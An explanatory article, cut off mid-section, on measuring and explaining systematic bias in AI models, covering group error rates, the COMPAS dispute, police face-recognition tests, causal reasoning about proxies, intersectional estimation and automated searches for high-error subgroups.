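# Using explanations to find and understand systematic bias in AI models

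## Systematic bias, group error rates and kinds of explanation

Systematic bias in an AI model is a repeatable shift in the model's outputs or errors that is associated with some attribute of the input, such as the sex of a job applicant or the background of a photograph. A biased model can still be right most of the time, so anyone who looks only at its average performance may not notice that its errors are concentrated among particular people or kinds of input. The best-known cases come from face recognition, hiring, lending, medicine and welfare, and more recently from language models. To find these biases and their causes, researchers and auditors rely heavily on explanation methods, which are procedures that give information about why a model produces its outputs.

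Every model makes mistakes, so the first step is to distinguish systematic errors from random ones. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) distinguish them by their average effect in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Random errors can distort any one result but balance out over many, whereas bias keeps shifting results in the same direction. Suppose a doctor uses body mass index (weight divided by the square of height) to judge a patient's risk of diabetes. An imprecise scale adds random error, which the doctor can mostly remove by weighing the patient twenty times and taking the average. But the index also runs too high for tall people because of how it scales with height, as the textbook chapter *Classification* points out, and repeated weighing doesn't correct that.

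Bias in the statistical sense is a patterned shift, and whether the shift is unfair is a separate question. Few people would call the index's trouble with height an injustice. Some definitions do include unfairness. In *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, Traag and Waltman (2024) define bias as an unjustified direct causal effect, and they add that no data can settle whether an effect is justified, because that is an ethical question. Separating the statistical question from the ethical one lets people agree on a measurement while they still disagree about what it means. US law uses different criteria from either definition. Schwartz and colleagues note that a hiring test may unlawfully screen out an applicant with a disability, and that checking whether disabled applicants as a group do as well as everyone else can miss this.

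### Error rates, and what an average can hide

In a hypothetical example, a lender uses a model to predict which applicants will default. Out of 1,000 applicants, 100 default and 900 repay. The model flags 70 of the defaulters and wrongly flags 90 of the people who repay.

- Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. Here that is 70 + 810 out of 1,000, or 88%.
- The false positive rate is the share of true negatives that the model marks as positive: 90 of the 900 repayers, or 10%.
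- The false negative rate is the share of true positives that the model misses: 30 of the 100 defaulters, or 30%.

A rule that predicted "will repay" for everybody would be 90% accurate on these applicants, more accurate than the model, but useless to the lender. This is one reason to look at the two kinds of mistake separately. The names for these mistakes can be confusing, because "positive" means different things in different settings. *Classification* notes that in default prediction it usually means the bad outcome, so a false positive is a creditworthy person who is wrongly predicted to default. In hiring, "positive" usually means a good candidate, so a good candidate who is wrongly rejected is a false negative.

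Many models produce a score instead of a yes or no. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the outcome occurs, so that among all applicants with a score of 20%, 20% default. With R for the score and Y = 1 for default, this means P(Y = 1 | R = r) = r for every score r. A score can be calibrated overall but not within each group. For example, among applicants who score 20%, the default rate could be 10% in one group and 30% in another. If each group makes up half of these applicants, the overall rate is still 20%. Calibration by group requires the equation to hold in each group separately, though even this guarantees nothing about any one applicant.

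A group here means a set of people or inputs that share stated attributes, such as women over 60. An error gap is the difference between two groups in a stated error rate. The rate has to be stated because two groups can have the same rate for one type of error and widely different rates for another.

Averages are good at swallowing error gaps. Suppose a model handles 4,000 cases. Three quarters of them come from group A, where it is 95% accurate, and the rest from group B, where it is 75% accurate. It makes 150 mistakes on the 3,000 cases from A and 250 mistakes on the 1,000 from B. That is 400 mistakes in 4,000 cases, so overall accuracy is 90%, which sounds respectable. Yet group B supplies a quarter of the cases and bears more than 60% of the mistakes. The arithmetic is just a weighted average:

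overall accuracy = 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 75% = 90%

The smaller the group, the less the gap affects overall accuracy. If B made up only 5% of cases, the same 20-point gap would lower overall accuracy from 95% to 94%.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the Cognitec software that British police used to search the Police National Database for unknown suspects. The laboratory ran photographs of 401 volunteers against about 180,000 custody images. In some searches, the database included a picture of the volunteer, which the software was supposed to find. In the others it did not, so any match above the chosen similarity threshold was a false positive. With the threshold at 0.8, the results were as follows.

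| People in the search photographs | Correct match found | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| White | 98.7% | 0.04% |
| Asian | 99.4% | 4.0% |
| Black | 99.2% | 5.5% |
| Black men | 98.9% | 0.4% |
| Black women | 99.4% | 9.9% |

The rate of correct matches shows almost no sign of bias, but false positive rates differ widely between groups. Few people belong to a group with a rate close to the overall 2.7%, and even the figure for Black people averages two groups with very different rates. These mistakes mainly harm people already in the database, who may become suspects. Most of the wrong candidates belonged to the same demographic category as the person in the search photograph.

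The laboratory used significance tests to estimate how often differences this large would appear by chance if there were no underlying difference. The gaps between White subjects and the others, and between Black women and Black men, were clearly significant. The gap between Asian and Black subjects was not significant. The margin of error on the White figure is as large as the figure itself, so the exact ratio between groups is unreliable. The laboratory also warns that the more comparisons an auditor runs, the more likely it is that one of them will look significant by chance.

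The threshold also matters. At 0.9 the false positives disappeared for every group, but a gap opened in correct matches, which the software found for 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of White subjects and 87% of Black subjects. An official *Summary* (2025) of the test acknowledged that, at the setting police used, the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in a limited set of circumstances, and announced that the Home Office had bought a replacement. Almost a year later, police inspectors still described an algorithm more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage. The problem is not limited to one product. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*,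 reports lasting demographic gaps in NIST's tests of face-recognition software.

### Four kinds of explanation

People who measure an error gap between groups usually want to know more. What they want to know varies, and "explanation" can mean at least four different things.

Some explanations show where a model's errors fall. The basic technique is disaggregated evaluation, which computes the same performance measure separately for each group, as the police test did. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, caution that even the best possible predictor can perform unequally across groups, so people can disagree about what a gap means. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) gives a finer-grained comparison, showing, for instance, at which levels of monthly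 income a model's predictions for two groups differ most. Often nobody has named the group in advance. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, look for sets of images that a classifier tends to get wrong and that share something a person can recognise and describe. Their definition of a systematic error subtracts the errors that even an ideal classifier would make because some images are ambiguous.

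An attribution scores how much each feature of the input contributed to an output. One way to compute it is occlusion, such as deleting a word from a sentence and measuring how much the model's hate-speech score changes. Attributions can reveal differences that error rates miss, since a model might be equally accurate for two groups while relying on different features for each. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls it procedural bias when a model reasons differently about people solely because of a protected attribute such as race or sex.

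It is less clear how far to trust attributions. In experiments on hate-speech detection, *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) found that the better methods, including occlusion, were good at picking out individual biased predictions. Surprisingly, a method's success at this did not depend on its fidelity, meaning how closely its explanations match what the model does. But *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* cites a 2020 proof that a broad class of explanation methods applied after training cannot reliably tell fair models from unfair ones. The two results are compatible, because a score can be good enough to pick out suspicious predictions for a person to check without being reliable evidence that the model is fair.

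Other explanations describe the effects of a change. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) uses "counterfactual explanation" to mean one that identifies changes to the input that would alter the prediction. For example, an applicant would have got the loan with another £200 a month in income. This explanation is local because it deals with a single prediction, whereas a global explanation summarises a model's behaviour across all its predictions. Systematic bias is a pattern over many predictions, so a single local explanation can only provide a clue. An auditor can look for the pattern by running many matched-pair tests, each of which compares the model's outputs on two inputs that differ only in the attribute under test.

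Finally, people may want to know what in the training or in the world produced the pattern. Schwartz and colleagues sort the sources into three categories: institutional practices that favour some groups, even when nobody intends it; statistical and computational problems, such as unrepresentative samples; and errors of judgement by the people who build and use the system. Metzen and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that fails on a cow standing on a beach. The background has become a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection to the task. This explanation suggests adding more pictures of cows in unusual places, while a high error rate for cows on beaches would not by itself show whether that repair would work.

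### Causes, confounders and mediators

Explaining what produced a bias requires some causal vocabulary, which an invented lending example can introduce. A town has two districts, East and West, and 1,000 people from each apply for a loan. The lender's model rejects 40% of applicants with thin credit files (little record of past borrowing) and 10% of everyone else. In East, 800 applicants have thin files, compared with 200 in West. The model therefore rejects 320 + 20 = 340 applicants from East and 80 + 80 = 160 from West. The rejection rates are 34% and 16%, a gap of 18 percentage points between the districts, even though the model's inputs don't include where applicants live.

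The credit file here is a proxy because it carries information about group membership without naming the group. Proxies are why deleting a sensitive attribute from the data often doesn't help. *Classification* gives the example of web browsing. Visiting Pinterest is only weakly correlated with being female, but a browsing history contains many such weak signals, and together they can identify a person's gender fairly well.

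The claim that living in East causes people to lose out on loans means that changing where someone lives would change their chance of getting one. Such a change is an intervention, an action that sets one thing to a chosen value and lets the consequences follow. The figures above come from observation rather than intervention, and they are consistent with two different explanations.

Suppose landlords in West run credit checks and turn away people with thin files, who end up renting in East. Their thin files also get them rejected for loans. A common cause like this, which makes two things go together when neither causes the other, is called a confounder. If someone moved from West to East tomorrow, their credit file would stay the same, and so would their chance of a loan.

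Suppose instead that East has no bank branch, so people who grow up there borrow less and have thin files. The district then affects the file, and the file affects the decision. This makes the file a mediator, a step on the path from a cause to its effect. If nothing else differs between the districts, growing up in East raises a person's chance of rejection from 16% to 34%, and opening a branch there might lower it.

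The counts are identical in both stories, and in both the gap disappears if an analyst compares only people with the same kind of file. In the landlord story, this comparison correctly shows that the district did not cause the gap, but in the bank story it removes the effect the analyst was looking for. Telling the two stories apart requires knowing whether the file or the address came first, and that information is not in the table of loan decisions.

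The result of an intervention also depends on what it changes. An auditor who adds a false address to the application form will see no change in either story, because the address is not one of the model's inputs. The district has no direct effect on the model's decision, but in the bank story it has an indirect one. Traag and Waltman make a similar point about redlining, the American practice of denying services such as insurance to people in certain areas. They argue that even if an insurer's use of postcodes were justified, racial exclusion from neighbourhoods would still produce a racial disparity in who gets insured.

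Suppose the auditor has measured the 18-point gap, traced all of it to the credit file and learned about the missing bank branch. She may still not know how far the gap would shrink if a branch opened, or whether a model retrained without the credit file would find another proxy. Whether she understands the bias yet depends on what a causal account of it must contain, which is one of two questions that run through this subject.

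The other question is whether a description of a model's biases can ever be complete. The police test compared people by sex, by three ethnic groups and by four age bands. Combining these gives 24 groups, with about sixteen volunteers in each. Each added attribute, such as glasses, lighting or the make of camera, multiplies the number of groups and leaves less evidence about each one. The attribute that matters most may also be one that nobody thought to record.

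## What unequal error rates do and do not show

Auditors often first find a bias by comparing a model's performance across groups, which is called disaggregated evaluation. A gap between groups may mean that the model serves one group worse, but it can also arise because the outcome is more common in one group, the test data leave people out, the recorded outcomes are wrong, or a group is so small that its error rate is mostly chance.

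### Base rates and error rates

A group's base rate, p, is the share of its members for whom the outcome occurs. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct. One equation relates p and PPV to the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR), so the four cannot all vary independently.

To derive it, take a group of N people. The outcome occurs for pN of them, and the model catches a share 1 − FNR of those, which makes pN(1 − FNR) true positives. Since a share PPV of the positive predictions are right and 1 − PPV are wrong, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true one. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people for whom the outcome does not occur gives the rate:

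FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a lender's model has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 applicants. In the first group p is 0.5, so 500 people will default and the model flags 350 of them. Since 70% of its flags are right, it flags 500 people in all, including 150 of the 500 who would have repaid, which gives an FPR of 0.30. In the second group p is 0.3. The model flags 210 of the 300 defaulters and 300 people in all, so it wrongly flags 90 of the 700 who would have repaid, and the FPR is about 0.13. A flag is equally reliable in both groups and the model misses the same share of defaulters, but applicants who would have repaid are more than twice as likely to be turned away in the first group.

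Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, drew the general conclusion. If two groups have different base rates and the PPV is the same in both, then the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal. (Perfect prediction is the exception.)

### The COMPAS dispute

This result largely explains the best-known argument about algorithmic bias. COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe (now Equivant), scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and looked up who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts any score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and gives these results.

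| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again (FNR) | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded in 2016 that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion and argues that COMPAS passes two other tests. Predictive parity requires the PPV to be the same for both groups, and it nearly is. Accuracy equity requires that someone who reoffends be as likely to outscore someone who doesn't among Black defendants as among White defendants. On a similar measure, ProPublica found almost no difference between White defendants (62.5%) and Black defendants (62.3%).

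Both sides had their figures right, and with base rates of 51% and 39% no imperfect tool could have satisfied both. But the difference in base rates explains only part of the gap in false positive rates. The rate for Black defendants is 1.9 times the White rate, and the equation splits that ratio into three factors. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63. COMPAS also correctly flags more of the Black reoffenders, 72% against 52%, which contributes a factor of 1.38. The slightly higher PPV for Black defendants reduces the ratio, contributing a factor of 0.85. The size and direction of the imbalance therefore depended on where the threshold fell among each group's scores as well as on the base rates.

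Chouldechova calculates that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the White level, while keeping the PPV equal, would raise their false negative rate from 28% to around 70%. Letting the PPV differ instead, for instance by using a different threshold for each group, can make both error rates equal across groups. Chouldechova thinks this may be the better choice in some cases.

The right measure depends on who is using it. A judge who sees a high score needs to know how likely the defendant is to be arrested again, and Northpointe's measure is the right one for that. A defendant who would not be arrested again cares about the chance of getting a high score anyway, which is what ProPublica measured. Suppose a court jailed everyone rated higher risk for 12 months and released the rest. Among people who would not have been arrested again, Black defendants would serve 5.4 months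 on average and White defendants 2.8, even though the rating is about equally reliable for both groups.

Northpointe also accused ProPublica of ignoring base rates and of setting the threshold for high risk too low. But the ratio between the two groups' false positive rates was larger at a higher threshold. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk, the rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for White defendants.

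ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* makes two arguments about base rates. The better one is a regression in which Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than White defendants of similar age, sex and criminal history, even after adjustment for later reoffending. Among people who were not arrested again, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. The remaining gap doesn't prove that COMPAS responds to race, because Chouldechova's regression assumes that each extra year of age changes the log odds of a high rating by the same amount. If COMPAS weighs age in some other way, part of the effect of age can appear as an effect of race.

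ProPublica's other argument rests on likelihood ratios, here the share of reoffenders rated higher risk divided by the share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk. The ratio was 2.23 for White defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. ProPublica inferred that a White defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, but in its own table, 59% of White defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. A higher score raises the odds of reoffending more for White defendants, but their odds start lower.

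### When performance should be equal

The equation holds whatever produced the base rates, so it cannot show whether a gap reflects a fault in the model. Knowing what gap the best possible model would leave helps answer that question. Pfohl and colleagues work this out for an ideal model that gives each person the true risk for someone with their recorded features. They consider several ways groups can differ, four of which are basic.

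| Pattern | What differs between the groups | What accounts for the gap, if the ideal model does not use group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The features, though people with the same features run the same risk | The features |
| Outcome shift | The risk that goes with the same features, because of something unrecorded | Neither the features nor the outcome |
| Label shift | The base rate, though people with the same outcome have similar features | The outcome |
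| Presentation shift | The features that go with the same outcome | Neither the features nor the outcome |

None of these patterns guarantees equal performance on every measure, but label shift guarantees equal false positive and false negative rates if the model doesn't use group membership. For example, a disease might affect 10% of one group and 30% of another but look the same in both. A test that catches 80% of ill people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people would then have equal error rates in the two groups, but a positive result would be correct 47% of the time in the first group and 77% in the second. Label shift is a natural assumption for a disease that produces symptoms. It suits reoffending less well, since a defendant's age and criminal record come before the outcome.

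A variable "accounts for" a gap if the gap vanishes once the groups have the same distribution of that variable. Pfohl and colleagues test this by reweighting the whole population to match one group's distribution of the variable, then comparing performance in the reweighted population with performance in that group.

In the earlier lending example, 80% of applicants in the East district have thin credit files, compared with 20% in West. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on thin files and 95% accurate on the others in both districts. Its accuracy is then 83% in East and 92% in West. If the auditor reweights all applicants so that 80% have thin files, accuracy is 83%, the same as in East, so the difference in credit files accounts for the gap.

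That explanation is statistical, and it leaves open why people in East have thin files. It also doesn't rule out a fault in the model. Thin files may be hard for any model to judge, or this model may have learned too little from them, and the reweighted figures would be the same in both cases. Pfohl and colleagues give the same warning about poorly fitted models. Splitting a disparity into causal paths requires stronger assumptions.

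When the researchers tried the method on Californian census data, the recorded features accounted for much of the difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups in predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. The features generally did not account for the differences in predicting whether a person had public health insurance. In that task, giving the model each person's race or ethnicity improved its predictions for nearly every group. People with the same recorded features but different backgrounds therefore seem to have had different chances of having public insurance, which a model without race or ethnicity as an input cannot reflect.

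### Missing people and wrong labels

The reweighting test assumes that the test data represent the people on whom the model will be used. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 people in both group A and group B have a disease, but half of the ill people in B never reach the hospital that keeps the records. The records then cover 900 people from B, of whom 100 are ill. A model that fits these records well will put the average risk in B at 11%, when the true risk is 20%. Checking calibration by group against the same records would not reveal this error.

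The damage from selection depends on what determines who gets into the data. According to Pfohl and colleagues, if selection depends only on features and group membership, an ideal model that uses both remains calibrated in the full population. If it depends only on the outcome, the model's risk estimates become wrong, but a given score still corresponds to the same risk in every group. If it depends on the outcome and the group together, as in the hospital example, the same score can also correspond to different risks in different groups. An auditor who has only the selected data cannot tell which case applies without knowing how people were selected.

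ProPublica's COMPAS data had a selection problem. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) plotted the dates when defendants were scored and found that some were too recent for a full two-year follow-up. ProPublica had dropped recently scored people who had not been arrested again but kept 998 who had. Without those 998, the base rate falls from 51% to 43% for Black defendants and from 39% to 30% for White defendants. The PPV also falls, to 55% for Black defendants and 49% for White defendants, so about half of the "higher risk" ratings were wrong.

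The false positive rates don't change, because they depend only on people who were not arrested again. The false negative rates barely change, because the 998 had similar scores to the other reoffenders. ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds despite its mistake. The correction mostly affects the PPV, the measure Northpointe preferred, where the gap between the groups grows from about four percentage points to six.

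Wrong labels are harder to correct. All of the COMPAS figures count arrests, while courts care about crimes, and Chouldechova notes that US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders from one group more often, comparisons between groups can mislead. (Wrong labels can also give a model its bias in the first place, if it learns from them.)

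In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) ask how many "hidden" reoffenders, people who committed a new crime without being caught, would overturn a conclusion. For simplicity, they assume that there are no false arrests and that all hidden reoffenders are White, so in effect they count only how many more White than Black reoffenders escape arrest.

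The method can test a common defence of COMPAS, that its error gaps merely reflect different base rates. If Black and White defendants really reoffend at the same rate, then 12% of the White defendants in ProPublica's data, or 294 people, reoffended without being caught. By the researchers' formulas, the result depends on how COMPAS rated those people.

| | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, as recorded | 45% | 28% |
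| White defendants, as recorded | 23% | 48% |
| White defendants, if all 294 were rated low risk | 29% | 60% |
| White defendants, if all 294 were rated higher risk | 5% | 37% |

Each extreme leaves both gaps open and widens one of them. Fogliato and colleagues prove that hidden reoffenders of this kind could not shrink both gaps at once. So the disparity would remain even if the groups reoffended at equal rates, and it might be worse than it appears in the arrest data.

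A few hidden offences could also overturn evidence in the tool's favour. COMPAS comfortably passes a standard statistical test of calibration across the two groups, but it would fail if just 20 more White people with a score of 8 had reoffended without being caught. Hidden offences could explain an apparent bias too. In sentencing data from Pennsylvania, a risk score that the researchers built seemed to overstate the risk for White offenders, but it could have been calibrated if about 7% of White reoffenders had escaped arrest.

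These worst cases assume that the hidden reoffenders are wherever they would change the result most, so they show what is possible given the arrest data, not what is likely. How plausible they are depends on the crime. Fogliato and colleagues cite limited evidence that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests for violent crime. The evidence of unequal policing is strongest for drug offences, where surveys suggest that White people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, but Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested.

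### Small groups and combined attributes

Even with representative data and correct labels, an auditor who divides people by several attributes at once soon has groups too small to estimate error rates reliably. Such groups are called intersectional. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients. The sample includes 2,689 women, but only 620 of them are over 80, and only six of those are Hispanic. Dividing the patients by sex, age band and ethnicity gives 32 groups, nearly half of which have fewer than 25 people. Auditors often leave out groups this small or merge them into an "other" category, where a serious problem can go unnoticed.

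Structured regression gets more out of the same data by letting related groups inform one another. It models the true error rate of each group as a sum:

error rate = baseline + sex + age + ethnicity + exact combination

Each term after the baseline is an adjustment, up or down. All the women in the sample help to estimate the adjustment for women, and likewise for people over 80 and for Hispanic patients. Only the last term relies on the six people who are all three. The auditor can add terms for other things that might affect errors, such as a patient's earlier hospital visits. The method then chooses the baseline and the adjustments that minimise

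Σ (n/σ²) × (predicted rate − observed rate)² + λ × (total size of the adjustments)

The sum runs over the groups. n is the number of people in a group and σ² measures the noise in a single observation, so large groups count for more. λ sets the size of the penalty on adjustments. When λ is zero, there is no penalty and the method returns each group's observed rate. When λ is very high, every group gets the same rate. To choose a value in between, the method repeatedly fits the model to nine tenths of the data and checks it on the remaining tenth.

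Suppose the model makes errors on three of the six elderly Hispanic women, an observed error rate of 50%. If the baseline is 20% and the adjustments for sex, age and ethnicity are 2, 5 and 3 points, these add up to an estimate of 30% for the group. The estimate moves towards 50% only if the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty, and six people are rarely enough data for that.

Herlihy and colleagues tested structured regression by drawing samples of 5,000 from about 74,000 hospital admissions and comparing each method's estimates with the rates in the full data. Structured regression was substantially more accurate than the rates observed in the samples, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its margins of error were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two older statistical methods that also pull estimates towards an average did about as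 well, but they lack an established way to compute margins of error for this purpose. However, pulling estimates towards an average makes a small group with a truly exceptional error rate look more ordinary than it is.

The same approach can test whether an intersectional group has more errors than its separate attributes predict. Suppose a speech-recognition system gets 10% of words wrong for White men, 15% for White women and 20% for Black men. Adding the differences gives a predicted rate of 25% for Black women. To test whether the actual rate differs, an auditor fits one model with terms for race and sex and another that also has a term for their combination, then checks whether the extra term improves the fit by more than chance would. The result depends partly on whether the models add differences or multiply ratios. An observed rate of 30% for Black women would be five points above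 the sum, but exactly what multiplying the ratios predicts (10% × 1.5 × 2).

Herlihy and colleagues ran this test on five commercial speech-recognition systems, using 4,282 recordings. When they treated every recording as independent, they found strong evidence of an effect specific to combinations of race and sex. But the recordings came from only 105 speakers, and a system that makes errors on one recording of a speaker will probably make errors on others. When the researchers averaged the results for each speaker, race and sex each still mattered, but the evidence for an extra effect of the combination disappeared. With so few speakers, the test could have missed such an effect.

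The diabetes model predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Its false positive rates varied with race, age and sex even after the researchers allowed for differences in medical history. The researchers detected no variation in its false negative rates, but the margins of error were so wide that they attributed this to a lack of data and did not treat it as evidence of equal performance.

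## Finding groups with high error that nobody has named

Comparing error rates only works for groups that somebody has thought to compare. ProPublica compared Black and White defendants because race was an obvious choice. But someone who believed that all the reviews were in English would not check how a model handles reviews in Spanish. A slice is a set of inputs that share a describable property and on which a model does unusually badly, whether or not anyone has named it.

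Many tools search for slices automatically. In a table, a slice is a combination of recorded attributes, so it already has a description. Photographs and text don't come with recorded attributes, so tools for them usually search a network's internal representation of the inputs, and someone then has to describe the result in words.

### Searching a table

Subset scanning looks for the group whose outcomes depart most convincingly from a model's predictions. In the version that Zhang and Neill (2017) present in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, a group can combine any selection of values from each attribute, such as men who are either under 25 or over 60. The scan scores a group by comparing two accounts of what happened to its members. On one account, the model's predicted probabilities are right. On the other, each member's true odds are the predicted odds multiplied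 by some number q. The score measures how much better the second account fits, with the best choice of q:

score = max over q of [ ln(q) × Σ yᵢ − Σ ln(1 − pᵢ + q × pᵢ) ]

The sums run over the members of the group, pᵢ is the predicted probability for person i, and yᵢ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a model gives each of 100 people a 50% risk of reoffending, and 60 of them reoffend. The best q is 1.5, because the observed odds are 60 to 40, and the score is about 2. With 1,000 people and the same rates, the score is about 20. So a modest bias in a large group can score higher than a severe bias in a tiny group.

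Four attributes with five values each already allow nearly a million groups, so the scan takes a shortcut:

1. Put the attributes in a random order.
2. Take the first attribute, lift any restriction on it, and find the selection of its values that gives the highest score while the other attributes stay as they are.
3. Do the same for each remaining attribute.
4. Repeat with new random orders until the score stops rising.

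The second step is fast because a mathematical property of the score lets the algorithm rank an attribute's values and check only a few selections. The result is approximately the highest-scoring group.

Some group will always deviate from the predictions by chance, so a high score by itself is weak evidence of bias. Zhang and Neill simulate outcomes assuming the model is right, run the whole search on the simulated data, and check how often the best score is at least as high as the best score on the real data. Because every simulation includes a full search, this comparison accounts for the number of groups searched.

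They tried the scan on ProPublica's COMPAS data. They first converted the scores of 6,172 defendants into predicted probabilities of reoffending, and the scan found two groups defined by prior offences. After they added prior offences to the predictions, a second scan found two more groups.

| Group | People | Predicted to reoffend | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than five prior offences | 1,215 | 60% | 72% |
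| No prior offences | 2,085 | 38% | 29% |
| Men under 25 | 1,101 | 50% | 60% |
| Women charged with misdemeanours who scored 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10 | 202 | 38% | 21% |

The scan found no significant racial bias. That doesn't contradict ProPublica, because the scan tests whether predicted risks match outcomes, and ProPublica's main finding concerned false positive rates.

The last group in the table is somewhat suspect. There is no obvious reason the predictions would be too high for women who scored 3 but not for women who scored 4, and the search could pick whichever scores raised the total. Picking the most extreme group also tends to exaggerate how extreme it is. In tests on other data, Zhang and Neill held back half of each dataset and found that the biases in the unused half were in the same direction but smaller.

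Even a small group can greatly affect a decision. In credit data, the scan found 825 borrowers, 1.7% of the total, for whom a model predicted a 90% rate of serious late payment when the true rate was 79%. These borrowers made up 470 of the 496 people in the riskiest 1%. Correcting the bias would reduce their number there to 286.

Divergence search lists every group above a minimum size. *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) defines a group's divergence as its error rate minus the overall error rate. Its algorithm builds up combinations of attributes and drops any that too few people share, since adding an attribute can't make a group larger. It keeps large enough combinations even when their error rates look normal, because men and young people could each have ordinary error rates while young men have a very high one.

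When Pastor and colleagues counted only high COMPAS scores as positive, the false positive rate was 9% overall but 68% for men under 25 with more than three prior offences. COMPAS also missed every reoffender among White defendants over 45 charged with misdemeanours, compared with 70% of reoffenders overall. The group of young men contains only about 2% of the defendants, and its false positive rate is calculated from the still smaller number who did not reoffend.

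An auditor who finds such a group will want to know which of its attributes matters most. Pastor and colleagues answer with Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. The idea is to start with everyone, add the group's attributes one at a time, and note how much each addition changes the divergence. The changes depend on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders. For an attribute a in a group defined by n attributes:

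share of a = Σ [ j! × (n − j − 1)! / n! ] × [ divergence(J and a) − divergence(J) ]

J runs over every subset of the other attributes, including the empty set, and j is the number of attributes in J. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orderings of the attributes in which exactly those in J come before a.

In an invented example, the divergence is 10 points for people under 25, 20 points for people with many prior offences, and 60 points for people who are both. If age comes first, it adds 10 points and prior offences add 50. If prior offences come first, they add 20 and age adds 40. Averaging over the two orders gives age a share of 25 points and prior offences a share of 35, which add up to 60. In the real COMPAS group, age and prior offences had shares of similar size, and being male had a small one. These shares describe a pattern in the data, and age would get the same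 share if it were only correlated with something unrecorded that affected the errors.

A newer method looks for the places where two populations differ from each other. In *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, Xu and Vreeken (2026) search for a rule, such as a range of ages combined with a range of cholesterol levels, that maximises

generality × difference − λ × remaining influence of the features

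Generality is high when the rule covers a good share of both populations. The difference term takes the people the rule covers and compares the distribution of their outcomes between the two populations. The last term, weighted by λ, is a penalty that grows if the recorded features still predict the outcome among those people.

The penalty discourages rules whose difference comes from other features. In the earlier lending example, the model rejected more applicants from East than from West because more of them had thin credit files. A rule that covers everyone has a large difference but also a large penalty, because credit files still predict rejection within it. If the rule covers only applicants with thin files, both the penalty and the difference disappear. Xu and Vreeken prove that a rule with no penalty always has no difference when the whole effect of group membership passes through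 the features, so a rule with a difference and no penalty is evidence of a direct effect. This causal interpretation depends on recording the right features, and they advise treating the results as hypotheses.

The two "populations" can also be two models. Xu and Vreeken trained a simple model and a more flexible one to predict who has a high income. Among people without a PhD who had medium to high capital gains, the simple model was wrong 20% of the time and the flexible one 3%. The simple model thus did badly on a group where high incomes were unusually common (two thirds of people, compared with a quarter of the whole population).

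### Searching images and text

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, layer by layer, before it produces an output. Inputs that the network treats as similar tend to have similar numbers in the last hidden layer, so each input can be pictured as a point in a space where similar inputs lie close together. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) search this space for regions of high error in *The Spotlight*. They place a "spotlight" with a centre and a width, and give each input a weight:

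weight = max(1 − τ × distance², 0)

The distance is measured from the centre, and a larger τ makes a narrower beam. The algorithm starts with a beam that covers the whole dataset, then moves and narrows it to maximise the weighted average loss (a measure of how wrong the model is). A minimum total weight, set at 2% of the data for images and 5% for other tasks, stops the beam from settling on a few outliers. To find another region, the algorithm reduces the losses it has already accounted for and searches again.

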